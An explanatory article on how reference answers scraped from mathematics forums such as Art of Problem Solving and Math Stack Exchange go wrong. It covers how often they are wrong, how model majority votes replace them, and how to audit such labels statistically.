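# Noisy reference answers from question-and-answer forums and their replacement by majority-vote model answers

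## What a reference answer is and why forums supply so many

A reference answer is the answer that a dataset stores with a question, and a person or program uses it to mark solutions right or wrong. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need hundreds of thousands of these answers. They need them most in mathematics, where the answer is often a single number or formula that a computer can check easily. Paying experts to write that many problems would be expensive, so dataset builders have turned to community question sites. The main ones are Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), where people discuss competition problems, and Math Stack Exchange. A forum answer is a reference answer that a builder extracts from a discussion on such a site.

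Many forum answers are wrong or incomplete, and others lose information when they are extracted from the discussion. A common remedy is to have a capable model solve each question many times and to store its most frequent final answer where the forum's is missing or looks unreliable. But the model's answer can also be wrong. A gold answer, meaning one known to be correct from a source independent of the models concerned, would settle any disagreement between the forum and the model, but the dataset's builder has none for a great many forum questions.

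### What the answer is for

Reference answers have three uses, and a wrong one does different damage in each.

Developers use reference answers to filter the examples on which they fine-tune, or further train, an existing model. They ask a strong model for worked solutions, discard those whose final answer doesn't match the reference answer, and train another model on the rest. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for OpenMathReasoning, NVIDIA's dataset of AoPS problems. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote 5.2 million solutions, and 3.2 million passed the filter. Because the filter compares only final answers, it keeps lucky guesses and discards sound solutions when the reference answer is wrong.

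Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model no worked solutions to copy. The model produces its own attempts, a program rewards each attempt whose final answer matches the reference answer, and training makes the rewarded kind of attempt more likely. The reference answer alone therefore determines which attempts the model learns from. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) counts reinforcement learning with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of a model's later training. One widely used problem set is DAPO-Math-17k. According to *Prune as You Generate* (2026), it combines problems from online mathematics resources with manual annotation and rewrites them so that each answer is an integer, which a program can read easily. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) trains on an NVIDIA mixture that includes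 this set.

A test uses reference answers as its key. In *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test called LiveAoPSBench from 3,863 questions that AoPS members posted in 2024, using answers from the same discussions as the key. Recent posts are useful for testing because a model whose training data ends earlier cannot have memorised them. A wrong answer in the key misstates how good a model is by penalising models that solved the problem, although the models do not learn anything false from it.

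### How the two kinds of forum work

Forums are attractive because they supply so many problems. GSM8K and MATH, two standard problem sets with expert-checked answers, contain about 8,500 and 12,500 problems. Mahdavi and colleagues count at least 15,000 mathematical questions posted by AoPS members each year. They note that even experts take a long time to write valid olympiad-level problems with correct solutions.

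The first post in an AoPS thread usually sets a problem, and the replies may contain a full solution, a bare number, a hint, or a complaint that the problem makes no sense. The thread does not mark which reply is correct. AoPS Wiki's *Community* page lists an upvote icon, described as a "like", but no icon for an accepted answer. Moderators can edit, move and delete posts, but this does not certify that the mathematics is correct. A dataset builder therefore has to identify the reply that answers the question, usually with a language model, which introduces its own errors. There are also few answers to cross-check, since more than 60 percent of the questions that Mahdavi and colleagues extracted had a single answer, about 24 percent had two and 8 percent had three.

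Stack Exchange, a network of question sites that includes Math Stack Exchange and the research-level MathOverflow, looks better suited to the purpose. Readers vote answers up or down, and an answer's score is the difference between the two counts. The asker, the one participant known to have needed help with the question, can also accept one answer by giving it a check mark. According to Stack Overflow's help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, acceptance means only that the answer worked for the asker and is not a final verdict on it. The asker may never come back when a better answer arrives. The guidance on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss the network's rules, tells askers to choose the answer that helped them most personally and allows them to accept one they wrote themselves.

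Votes add more judges, but those judges are not independent. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, analysed 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. They found that both voters and askers relied on shortcuts, such as an answer's place in the list and the share of the page it filled. Voters were also more likely to pick an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although the only visible change was the check mark. An accepted answer's high score is therefore partly a result of its acceptance. The reliance on shortcuts grew with the number of answers on the page, even though votes might be expected to help most when there are many answers to choose from.

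This evidence shows how people choose answers but gives no error rate for the answers they chose. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to an error rate. It reports that language models asked to pick the best answer to programming questions agreed with the accepted one between 47 and 68 percent of the time. This range cannot be used to estimate how many accepted answers are false, because an answer can be correct without being the best on the page, and because the questions were about programming rather than mathematics.

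*A Mathematical Forum Platform for Collaborative Problem Solving and Dataset Generation* (2026) takes a more favourable view, treating many upvotes together with acceptance as "strong evidence of correctness". This is reasonable as a statement about odds, since many readers have seen a popular answer and any of them could have objected. It helps less with ordinary questions, because in the data of Burghardt and colleagues, 42 percent of questions drew only one answer, and even outside the boards on site policy, askers accepted an answer only 59 percent of the time.

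### How much the forums supply

OpenMathReasoning and AoPS-Instruct, the training set that accompanies LiveAoPSBench, both come from AoPS. Nemotron-Math (Du, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2025) combines AoPS problems from OpenMathReasoning with a larger set from Math Stack Exchange and MathOverflow.

| Dataset | Forum | Size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathReasoning | AoPS | 540,000 | Problems left after cleaning |
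| AoPS-Instruct | AoPS | about 650,000 | Question-answer pairs |
| Nemotron-Math | Stack Exchange | 651,000 | Problems before removal of easy ones |

The figures are not directly comparable, because AoPS-Instruct counts question-answer pairs, and a question with three answers yields three pairs. Mahdavi and colleagues began with 1,076,712 AoPS threads, of which 478,337 contained a mathematical question. Moshkov and colleagues therefore overstate the number of distinct questions in AoPS-Instruct when they list it as 650,000 "problems" beside their own 540,000.

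A large stock of questions is also not a large stock of answers. Of OpenMathReasoning's 540,000 problems, only 190,000 came with a final answer that the builders could extract from the thread. Another 90,000 had none. The remaining 260,000 started as proof problems, which a model rewrote into questions with a final answer, so the original thread need not contain an answer to the new question at all. For both of these groups the most common model answer became the reference answer. Nearly two-thirds of the collection thus had no forum answer to begin with, and the builders were filling gaps far more than they were overruling anybody. (The public version is smaller than the one in the paper: NVIDIA's *OpenMathReasoning* page lists 306,000 problems with solutions and 193,000 without.)

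Proof problems that aren't rewritten as short-answer questions fall outside this scheme, because they have no short answer to compare. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used 15,879 AoPS proof problems to train a system that reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they had models grade the written proofs.

### Eight samples of one question

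If someone rolls two fair dice, what is the probability that the highest number showing is 4? Of the 36 equally likely rolls, four have a 4 on the first die and at most 4 on the second, and four have a 4 on the second die and at most 4 on the first. Both groups include the double four, so there are seven distinct rolls and the answer is 7/36.

Now let a model try it eight times. Each complete attempt is a sample. Attempts differ because a language model picks each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The instructions usually ask the model to put its final answer, and nothing else, inside a marked box, so that a program can copy out the contents and ignore the reasoning. Suppose the eight boxes (the samples are invented) look like this:

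| Final answer | Samples | How the model got there |
|---|---|---|
| 7/36 | 2 | Correct count |
| 14/72 | 1 | Correct count, fraction not reduced |
| 2/9 | 1 | Counted the double four twice |
| 8/36 | 1 | Counted the double four twice, fraction not reduced |
| 1/6 | 2 | Forgot the double four |
| none | 1 | Ran out of space before finishing |

A program that compares characters would find a tie here, with two votes for 7/36 and two for 1/6, because it would treat 14/72 as a different answer from 7/36. Counting the votes correctly requires an answer judge, a program or model that decides whether two final answers are equivalent. Some judges apply fixed rules of arithmetic and algebra. Others are language models, which handle odd notation better but can be wrong. Both OpenMathReasoning and Nemotron-Math used a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to compare solutions with their expected answers.

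With equivalent forms counted together, 7/36 has three votes, and 2/9 and 1/6 have two each. The most frequent final answer, here 7/36, is conventionally called the majority-vote answer, even though it has only three of the eight votes. In practice the sets of samples are somewhat larger. Moshkov and colleagues drew up to 32 per problem for OpenMathReasoning, and Du and colleagues voted over 16.

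The pass rate is the share of a model's samples that match the reference answer. If the dataset stores 7/36, the pass rate is 3/8. If the forum poster also counted the double four twice, the dataset stores 2/9 and the pass rate drops to 2/8. A filter then keeps the two samples with the poster's mistake and discards the three correct ones. The majority vote stays the same because it doesn't use the reference answer, so it can serve as a replacement. But it protects only against the forum's mistakes. If two of the three correct samples had also counted the double four twice, 2/9 would have won by four votes to two, and this false majority would have matched the forum's answer.

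Dataset builders also use the pass rate to measure difficulty. Du and colleagues dropped problems with a pass rate above 0.8, which they considered too easy to teach their models much. This cut the number of Stack Exchange problems from 651,000 to 262,000 and the number of AoPS problems from 175,000 to 85,000. A low pass rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because either a hard problem or a wrong stored answer can cause it.

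In test results, the same two quantities are called "pass@1" and "maj@k". Pass@1 is a model's average accuracy over separate attempts, and maj@k is its accuracy when the majority vote of k attempts counts as its answer. On the dice question, with the correct key, this model would score 37.5 percent on pass@1 and 100 percent on maj@8.

### Teacher labels and self-labels

Once stored, a majority-vote answer looks like any other reference answer. The dataset *Nemotron Math v2* is unusual because it records whether an answer was replaced. Each record has fields for the expected answer and the original expected answer, plus a true-or-false flag for whether the majority answer replaced the original. For a calculus exercise from AoPS, both fields hold the same derivative and the flag is false.

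How a label is used matters as much as its source. A teacher label is a reference answer that one model produces and developers use to train a different model. OpenMathReasoning's voted answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and were used to train Qwen2.5 models, while Nemotron-Math's came from gpt-oss-120b and were used to train Qwen3 models. A teacher's mistakes pass to the student, but training the student does not change the teacher, so the quality of the labels stays the same.

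A self-label comes from the same model that is then trained or tested on it. In training, the model is rewarded for matching its own most frequent answer, so if that answer is wrong, training makes the error more common in the next vote. In a test, the model gets credit for a mistake it makes consistently, and other models are marked wrong for solving the problem correctly.

The distinction depends on who supplied the label, regardless of who wrote the solution. For one part of OpenMathReasoning, Moshkov and colleagues had an intermediate version of their own 14-billion-parameter model write solutions that use computer code, and removed those with an incorrect final answer. The model wrote its own training text, but the answers used to check its solutions came from the forum or the two teachers.

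## How forum answers go wrong, and how often

An AoPS thread goes through several automatic steps before it becomes a question with a reference answer, and nearly every step can turn a correct reply into a wrong label. In the pipelines behind OpenMathReasoning and AoPS-Instruct, for example, language models read the threads, and no person checks the training questions one by one.

### From thread to stored answer

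More than half of all AoPS threads pose no mathematical problem. Mahdavi and colleagues used a language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to classify each thread by whether its first post contained a concrete mathematical question. Wrongly accepting a thread is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the later steps will search for an answer that may not exist, while a rejection only removes one problem from a large dataset. The model is given only the first post at this stage, so it also misses any reply that points out a misprint in the problem.

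Moshkov and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to extract 580,000 problems from the first posts of 620,000 threads, which excluded the middle-school board. They asked the model to rephrase each problem concisely and strip out anecdotes and commentary. Rephrasing can remove a condition that the answer depends on, as it does in one of the worked examples in their prompt. A forum member asks how many ways there are to label the corners of a tetrahedron with the digits 1 to 4 if rotated copies count as the same, and then asks a question "along the same lines" about painting the faces of a cube in six different colours. The extracted version of the cube question leaves out the condition about rotations, which changes the answer from 30 to 720. A correct forum reply of 30 would therefore be paired with a question that many people would answer with 720.

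The same model then marks proof problems for separate treatment and removes about 30,000 multiple-choice, yes-or-no and invalid problems. Moshkov and colleagues told it that more than 99 percent of problems would be valid, that it should keep a problem when uncertain, and that it should not consider whether a solution exists. These instructions prioritize keeping good problems. Under them, the model removes "Find the area of square T?", which refers to a missing picture, but keeps a problem whose conditions contradict each other.

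Proof problems have no final answer to extract, so Moshkov and colleagues had the model turn each one into a question that has one. In both worked examples in the prompt for this step, the converted question is broken. One original, from the 2005 USA Mathematical Olympiad, asks for a proof that two equations in x, y and z have no solution in integers. The converted version asks for the sum of all possible values of x and no longer mentions integers. Since the first equation factors as (x³ + 1)(x³ + y) = 147¹⁵⁷, every real x except −1 belongs to a solution, so the sum does not exist. A solver who guesses that the question meant integers finds no solutions and can at best answer 0.

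The other example concerns triangles whose corners lie on the parabola y = x² at points with whole-number coordinates. The original problem is to prove that for every n some such triangle has area (2ⁿm)², where m is odd. The converted problem, which drops m, is to find the smallest c such that a triangle with corners at x = 0, b and c has area exactly (2⁴)² = 256. No such triangle exists. Its area would be bc(c − b)/2, so bc(c − b) would have to be 512. Then b, c and c − b would all be powers of two, which requires b = c − b, but 2b³ = 512 has no whole-number solution.

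Two examples are too few to judge the conversions by, and the model may have converted most problems sensibly. But it used these two as patterns when it produced 260,000 questions, nearly half of the collection. For each question, the builders stored the most common model answer, whether or not the question had an answer.

For the other 280,000 problems, the model searched the replies for a final answer and found one for 190,000, or 68 percent. Many replies contain no final answer. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,433 replies from AoPS threads on known contest problems. They kept 32,120 after dropping posts that were very short, had no mathematical notation, or only offered thanks or moved the thread back to the top of the board.

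When a reply does contain an answer, the extractor has little evidence for judging whether it is correct. The worked example in Moshkov and colleagues' extraction prompt is a thread about a fourth-degree equation with two unknown coefficients. The model response in the example accepts the answer in the first reply because "none of the other posts contradicts it". That answer is correct, but as a general rule this treats silence as agreement, and most questions get only one answer, so there is usually no second answer to contradict the first.

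Mahdavi and colleagues instead had Llama 3.1 70B list every reply that might answer the question, and kept them all. Qwen 2.5 72B then rewrote each reply as a numbered, step-by-step solution with the final number in a box, because models trained on the terse originals did worse on tests. They asked Qwen for a formal and complete version but did not ask it to check whether the solution was right, so a mistaken reply comes out looking as careful as a correct one.

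Rewriting can also damage a good reply. In one thread, a poster shows that a 5 × 5 board with a certain square removed cannot be covered by L-shaped pieces of three squares. The poster marks 16 squares so that every piece must cover at least two of them. Eight pieces then cover at least 16 marked squares, so removing any marked square makes the covering impossible. The rewritten solution puts the number of marked squares at 13. It still reaches the right conclusion, but with 13 the same argument would rule out every board with a missing square, including the one without its centre, which the pieces can cover when paired into four 2 × 3 blocks. Mahdavi and colleagues present this as a failure of the rewriting model, and a filter that compares only final answers would not detect it.

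The last step, decontamination, removes questions that also appear in well-known tests, so that a model cannot do well on those tests by remembering the answers. Mahdavi and colleagues deleted training questions that shared ten consecutive words with a test question, while Moshkov and colleagues used a language model to look for close matches. Neither method changes any answers, but the deleted questions are often ones that have a checked answer elsewhere, so the builder has fewer questions on which to test the forum's reliability.

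### Kinds of error

Sometimes the poster is wrong. The forum member who asked about the tetrahedron took the 24 ways of placing four digits and divided by 4 to allow for rotations, which gives 6. But a tetrahedron has 12 rotations, so the answer is 2. Posters also correct their answers by editing them. In the thread about the fourth-degree equation, the member who wrote the accepted answer thanks another member for catching mistakes in it. A copy of the page made before such an edit would preserve the wrong version, with no sign in the dataset that a better one exists.

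A more awkward kind of error is the answer that is true but incomplete. Mahdavi and colleagues show a thread that asks for the solutions of

x³ + px² + (p − 1 + 1/(p − 1))x + 1 = 0

in terms of p. The only reply notes that x = 1 − p works and leaves the other roots to the quadratic formula. That is a perfectly good reply to a person. The rewriting model expanded it into eleven steps, checked the root by substitution, and gave x = 1 − p as the solution. When p is below 1 or above 5, there are two more real roots, so a solver who finds all three gives a different answer from the stored one and loses the mark for being thorough.

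A thread can contain conflicting answers even when no poster is mistaken. In another example from Mahdavi and colleagues, the problem is to find all pairs of positive integers (k, l) with kˡ/lᵏ = k!/l!. One poster assumes k ≥ l to save work, and finds the pairs with k = l and the pair (2, 1). A second poster also lists (1, 2). The first poster's assumption means that each pair can also be reversed, but the rewritten version of that reply gives only (k, k) and (2, 1) as its final answer. The dataset's examples therefore include two different final answers to the same question, and only the second is complete.

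Some questions have several correct answers that are not equivalent. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test from Puzzling Stack Exchange, where people set riddles, ciphers and mathematical puzzles for one another. One of the researchers, who knows the site well, estimates that about 5 percent of its puzzles have more than one valid answer. The asker can accept only one, but askers often confirm others in the comments.

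Some forum questions are themselves faulty. In one geometry thread, the poster draws perpendiculars AA′ and BB′ to the plane of an equilateral triangle ABC and asks for the angle between the planes ABC and A′B′C′, but never defines C′. The person who replied evidently took C′ to be C, which gives 45 degrees. The rewritten solution repeats this answer but restores the undefined C′. A solver who assumes a third perpendicular CC′ may get a different angle, and the post doesn't rule that answer out.

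The extractor can also take the wrong line from a correct reply. On Puzzling Stack Exchange, people hide their solutions in spoiler blocks. Sharma and colleagues at first stored the first spoiler block of each accepted answer. For one puzzle this produced "B and A in a Bacon cipher", a remark about how the code works. The solution, TRON, came three blocks later. In about 10 percent of answers with several spoiler blocks, the first was a step in the reasoning. They switched to extracting answers with a language model for the 355 puzzles on which they tested models, but the short answers released for all 23,777 puzzles still come from the spoiler blocks and include the older method's mistakes.

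Answers can also go out of date, although this rarely affects contest problems. The number 2⁸²⁵⁸⁹⁹³³ − 1 was the correct answer to "What is the largest known prime?" from December 2018 until October 2024, and it has been wrong since. Answers about software go out of date faster. Votes don't reliably correct for this, because older answers tend to stay on top. Spangher and colleagues compared 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question on Math Stack Exchange and found that the earlier answer had the higher score in 67 percent of them. Among pairs whose scores differed by at least five votes, the figure was 76 percent. Early answers may be better on average, but they have also had longer to collect votes.

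These errors need different repairs. Going back to the thread can fix an answer taken from the wrong line, but not a poster's mistake. A majority vote among models might fix the poster's mistake. Neither method fixes the question with the undefined C′, which the builder has to repair or delete.

### What the measured rates count

A label error rate is the share of wrong reference answers in a given set of questions. The few published figures for forum answers are based on different comparisons, and most do not measure whether the mathematics is correct.

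| Check | Items | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 386 test questions | The forum posts | 92% correct, 5% incorrect, 3% without a concrete answer |
| Spangher and colleagues | 15,642 solution posts | Official contest answers | Answer extracted from 65%, of which 76% matched |
| Sharma and colleagues, spoiler blocks | 50 puzzles | The accepted answer | 5 wrong |
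| Sharma and colleagues, language model | The same 50 | The accepted answer | 46 correct, 2 with surplus text, 2 unverifiable |

Mahdavi and colleagues had ten graduate students check a random tenth of LiveAoPSBench, with two students reviewing each question. The students compared the stored answer with the original posts and marked whether the two agreed. This measures how faithfully the pipeline copied the forum. If a poster made a mistake and the models copied it accurately, the correct mark was "yes". Mahdavi and colleagues did not verify the solutions themselves, and they acknowledge that the posters' answers may contain errors.

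The percentages are shares of 772 annotations, two for each of 386 questions. Five percent is about 39 annotations, which could cover as few as 20 questions if the annotators always agreed, or as many as 39 if they never did. It is safer to calculate the sampling error from the number of questions, because two opinions about the same question are not independent. The standard error of a 5 percent rate in 386 questions is √(0.05 × 0.95/386), or 1.1 percentage points. That gives a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 8 percent, or roughly 120 to 300 of the test's 3,863 questions.

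The annotators also made mistakes. Mahdavi and colleagues describe two cases in which the annotators disagreed, and the stored answer was right in both. In one, the post states that a length is 12, but one annotator marked the stored answer of 12 as inconsistent with it. In the other, the question asks for the sum of a number's digits. The poster stopped at 401, and one annotator did not see that the stored answer, 5, is 4 + 0 + 1. So some of the 5 percent are false alarms. There may also be real errors that both annotators missed.

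A larger problem is that the questions were filtered before the check. Mahdavi and colleagues had two models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, rewrite each reply, and they removed 1,553 of 5,416 questions because the resulting answers were inconsistent. The annotators therefore saw only the 71 percent of questions on which the models agreed. Two different answers cannot both be faithful copies of one reply, so if all the disagreements were genuine, at least one model was wrong on 29 percent of the questions, and the models' average error rate was at least 14 percent. These figures are probably too high, since the program that compared the answers can miss equivalent forms and some threads hold conflicting answers. But AoPS-Instruct, the training set, was rewritten only once, with no second model for comparison, so there is no good reason to assume its error rate is as low as the test's 5 percent.

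As further evidence of their test's quality, Mahdavi and colleagues cite a strong correlation between models' scores on it and on OlympiadBench, a test that people checked by hand. This supports the test's ranking of models but is little evidence of a low label error rate, because wrong labels scattered at random would lower every model's score by a similar proportion and leave the ranking much as it was.

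Only Spangher and colleagues compare forum answers with gold answers. They studied what makes people prefer one text to another, and the correctness of a forum post was just one of the features they recorded. They matched AoPS threads to contest problems whose official answers are public, then used a program to extract each post's final answer. The program took the contents of a box if there was one, otherwise a multiple-choice letter at the end of the post, and failing that, the last whole number. It extracted an answer from 65 percent of the 15,642 posts, or about 10,200, and about 2,400 of these answers did not match the official one.

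A mismatch can arise in several ways, and Spangher and colleagues do not break the mismatches down by cause, so their results do not show that AoPS members get a quarter of contest problems wrong. The poster may have made a mistake. The post may be a hint or a partial solution, in which case the last whole number in it may not be the answer. The program may have missed an answer written as a fraction and taken some other number. The thread may also be about a different problem, which they estimate happens in 1 to 2 percent of their matches.

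The extraction rates are consistent with this reading. The program found an answer in 97 percent of posts about the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers. It found one in only 33 to 48 percent of posts about the American Mathematics Competitions, where the official answers are letters that posters often leave out. A program that accepts any whole number will find one in nearly every AIME post, whether or not the post contains an answer. The 24 percent mismatch rate is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the posters' own error rate in this set.

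The ceiling does not apply to ordinary threads, though, because a homework question with one reply lacks the published answer and wide discussion that a contest problem has. The figure also counts posts, while a dataset needs one answer per question, and a language model that reads the whole thread should choose better than a program that reads a single post. One wrong label in four is about right as an estimate for a builder who takes one arbitrary reply and extracts a number from it mechanically.

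Human error is easier to separate from extraction error on Puzzling Stack Exchange, because the person who posts a puzzle nearly always knows the solution. The same member of Sharma and colleagues' team estimates that roughly 99 percent of accepted answers there are correct, an informed guess that is plausible given how the site works. Yet the method that stored the first spoiler block got 5 of the 50 sampled puzzles wrong. With so few puzzles, the 95 percent interval for the error rate is wide, about 4 to 21 percent, but even its lower end is well above the 1 percent expected from human error, so most of the wrong labels came from the extraction.

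The 99 percent figure cannot be applied to Math Stack Exchange, where askers accept answers to questions they could not solve themselves. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an average of 3.3 percent of labels are wrong in widely used machine-learning benchmarks. Moshkov and colleagues report the number of OpenMathReasoning problems at each stage but no error rate for the 190,000 answers they extracted. An educated guess, consistent with the evidence above, is that between 5 and 15 percent of extracted forum answers are wrong, though the rate could differ a good deal from one board to another.

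### Why the rate is higher where it matters

Even an accurate error rate for a whole dataset would be too low for hard problems, which developers care about most. Posters are more likely to make mistakes on these problems, and fewer readers can correct them. Their answers also tend to have several cases or parts, so the poster and the extractor can each leave more out. None of the checks above includes error rates by difficulty, so the size of the difference is unknown.

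Filtering out easy questions also raises the label error rate, because a wrong label lowers a question's pass rate and so helps the question survive the filter. Du and colleagues' filter kept about 40 percent of their Stack Exchange problems. If 5 percent of a collection's labels were wrong and such a filter removed none of them, about 12 percent of the remaining labels would be wrong. Moshkov and colleagues went further in a second round of training, using only olympiad-board problems that Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct had solved in at most 30 percent of its attempts. Their fine-tuning data had some protection, since a question with a wrong label contributed no solutions if none matched that label. In reinforcement learning, such a question can stay in the training set.

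Wrong labels are also concentrated among questions where the models' answers differ from the forum's. The calculation below uses invented but plausible figures for 1,000 ordinary questions and 1,000 hard ones. It assumes that when the forum is wrong, the models' majority-vote answer repeats the mistake 4 percent of the time.

| | Ordinary questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 50 | 100 |
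| Majority-vote answer wrong when the label is right | 10% | 50% |
| Disagreements where the label is right | 95 | 450 |
| Disagreements where the label is wrong | 48 | 96 |
| Share of disagreements where the label is wrong | 34% | 18% |

Among ordinary questions, a label that differs from the models' answer is about seven times as likely to be wrong as a label picked at random. The labels that match are nearly all right, with only 2 errors in 857. On the hard questions, twice as many labels are wrong, but a disagreement is weaker evidence against the forum because the models also make many more mistakes. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a tournament problem on which 67 of 128 samples gave the same wrong answer and only 45 were right. Counting disagreements therefore doesn't give the forum's error rate, and someone has to look at the questions to find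 it.

### How to audit a sample

The number of labels an auditor needs to check, n, depends on the error rate, p, and the acceptable margin of error, d. For a simple random sample at 95 percent confidence, n is approximately 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d². Estimating the error rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 labels if 5 percent are wrong, 860 if 10 percent are, and 1,800 if 25 percent are. The size of the dataset makes almost no difference. Mahdavi and colleagues' 386 questions were therefore nearly enough to estimate the overall error rate, but far too few to compare geometry with algebra, or easy questions with hard ones.

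An auditor can do better by dividing the dataset into groups, or strata, that are likely to have different error rates. For forum labels, the obvious way to divide the questions is by whether the models' answer matches the forum's. The auditor can also divide them by the number of replies, the type of answer, and whether the problem began as a proof. The auditor samples each group separately and weights each group's result by its share of the dataset.

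The overall estimate has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the collection. Suppose model answers differ from 15,000 of the labels in a collection of 100,000 questions, and an auditor checks 200 of these disputed labels and 200 of the undisputed ones. The auditor finds that 70 of the disputed labels and 2 of the undisputed labels are wrong. Pooling the results gives 72 errors in 400, or 18 percent, which is about three times too high because disputed labels make up half the sample but only 15 percent of the collection. The correct estimate is 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 35%, or 6.1 percent. Its margin of error is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 for a simple random sample of 400 labels.

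Lin and colleagues developed a more elaborate version of this method for wildlife records, where classifiers label animals in camera pictures and experts are expensive. They allocate reviews to each group in proportion to its number of unchecked records multiplied by the uncertainty about their labels. In the example above, this would give the disputed questions 46 percent of the reviews, although they make up 15 percent of the collection. They also reserve some reviews for every group, however safe it looks. This matters for forum labels because cases where the models and the poster made the same mistake fall in the undisputed group, and an auditor who checks only disagreements will never find them.

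An auditor who recalculates the margin of error after every label, and stops as soon as the result looks good enough, is more likely to get a misleading result, because the ordinary formula assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. For every possible error rate, the method keeps a running total of the evidence against it and discards the rate once the total passes a threshold. The threshold is high enough that the true rate has only a small chance of ever being discarded, however long the audit goes on.

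Lin and colleagues' method greatly reduced the number of reviews needed to estimate the error rate in 33,403 labels from Kenya to within 2 points at 95.5 percent confidence. It typically took 603 reviews, while an earlier type of confidence sequence typically took 4,021 and a classical bound that makes no assumptions about the data required 4,154. The ordinary approximation needed 1,481, and even that calculation used the true variability of the errors, which an auditor does not know beforehand. Much of the reduction depended on errors clustering by camera station and species. Forum errors may cluster less neatly, so a builder may not get the same reduction.

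Their wildlife data also illustrate why one overall error rate is not enough. The diversity index was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after experts corrected them. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the record, whereas confusing two common antelopes changes very little. The effects of mislabelled mathematics questions vary just as much. A question does no harm if the difficulty filter will remove it, but counts thirty times if it contributes thirty solutions to a training set. The audit should therefore cover the dataset as developers will use it, after filtering, with each question weighted by how often it appears.

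The audit procedure matters as much as the sample size. The graduate students in Mahdavi and colleagues' check saw the stored answer from the start, which makes it easy to accept one that is plausible but wrong. It is better for the auditor to solve the problem or look up an official answer before seeing the stored answer and the forum thread. The auditor can then record separately whether the question has a single answer, whether the poster got it right, and whether the pipeline copied it correctly. A second person should repeat the work, and a third should settle any disagreements.

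Statistical guarantees cover only random sampling error. Lin and colleagues' method assumes the expert's verdict is correct, which is reasonable for a picture of a lion but less so for an olympiad problem that takes an expert an hour. Auditors can measure their own reliability by including contest problems with official answers in the audit, without knowing which ones they are. If they misjudge 3 percent of those problems, their own mistakes may account for most of an estimated label error rate of 5 percent.

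## What agreement among sampled answers shows

Experts can check only a sample of forum answers, but a majority vote can be run on every question. The argument for trusting the vote is that the samples are independent attempts, that the model gives the right answer more often than any other, and that wrong answers vary because there are many ways to go wrong. Drawing all the samples from one model practically guarantees independence. But on many hard questions the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, and then drawing more samples does not help.

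### From juries to language models

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematics of majority voting in 1785, with juries in mind. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which uses voting to classify speakers at city council meetings, gives the classical form of his theorem. Each of M voters chooses between a right and a wrong option, independently of the others, and is right with probability p. For an odd number of voters, the majority is right with probability

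P = Σ C(M, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above M/2.

Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of M, so each term is the chance that exactly k votes are right. If a model is right 60 percent of the time, 15 samples give a correct majority about 79 percent of the time, and 101 samples about 98 percent. When p is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. A model that is right 40 percent of the time gives a correct majority about 21 percent of the time with 15 samples, and about 2 percent with 101.

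Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for estimating clinicians' error rates when several clinicians have assessed the same patients and nobody knows the true answers. The method estimates the true answers from the clinicians' votes, estimates each clinician's error rates against those answers, gives more weight to the more reliable clinicians, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This reweighting doesn't help when every vote is a sample from the same model, because all the votes then have the same error rates. The method also assumes that voters err independently, so it can treat a widely shared mistake as the true answer.

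Xuezhi Wang and colleagues (2022) applied voting to language models, under the name self-consistency, to improve the models' answers. Storing the winning answer as a label requires a more reliable vote.

### Errors that more samples remove

The population mode is the answer a model would give most often if it answered the same question indefinitely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use it to separate two causes of a wrong majority answer. Either the population mode is wrong, or it is right but another answer happens to be more common in the samples.

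For a question with two possible answers, let g be the distance between one half and the model's chance of being right. The probability that the majority of m samples differs from the model's more likely answer is at most exp(−2mg²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent draws falls far from its expected value. The bound is loose: at g = 0.1, it gives 74 percent for 15 samples, while the true probability is 21 percent. It takes 150 samples to bring the bound below 5 percent, but about 65 are enough to bring the true probability below that level. Halving g quadruples the number of samples the bound requires.

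Let V denote the probability of such a mismatch. If the population mode is right, the vote is wrong with probability V. If the mode is wrong, the vote is wrong with probability 1 − V, and the builder gets a correct label only when chance produces an unrepresentative set of samples, which becomes less likely as more samples are drawn. If every question in a collection has a margin of at least g, the vote's overall error rate is within exp(−2mg²) of the share of questions with a wrong mode. Extra samples do not reduce that share. The builder also cannot find those questions by counting votes, because a model that gives a false answer 90 percent of the time produces the same pattern of votes as one that gives the right answer that often.

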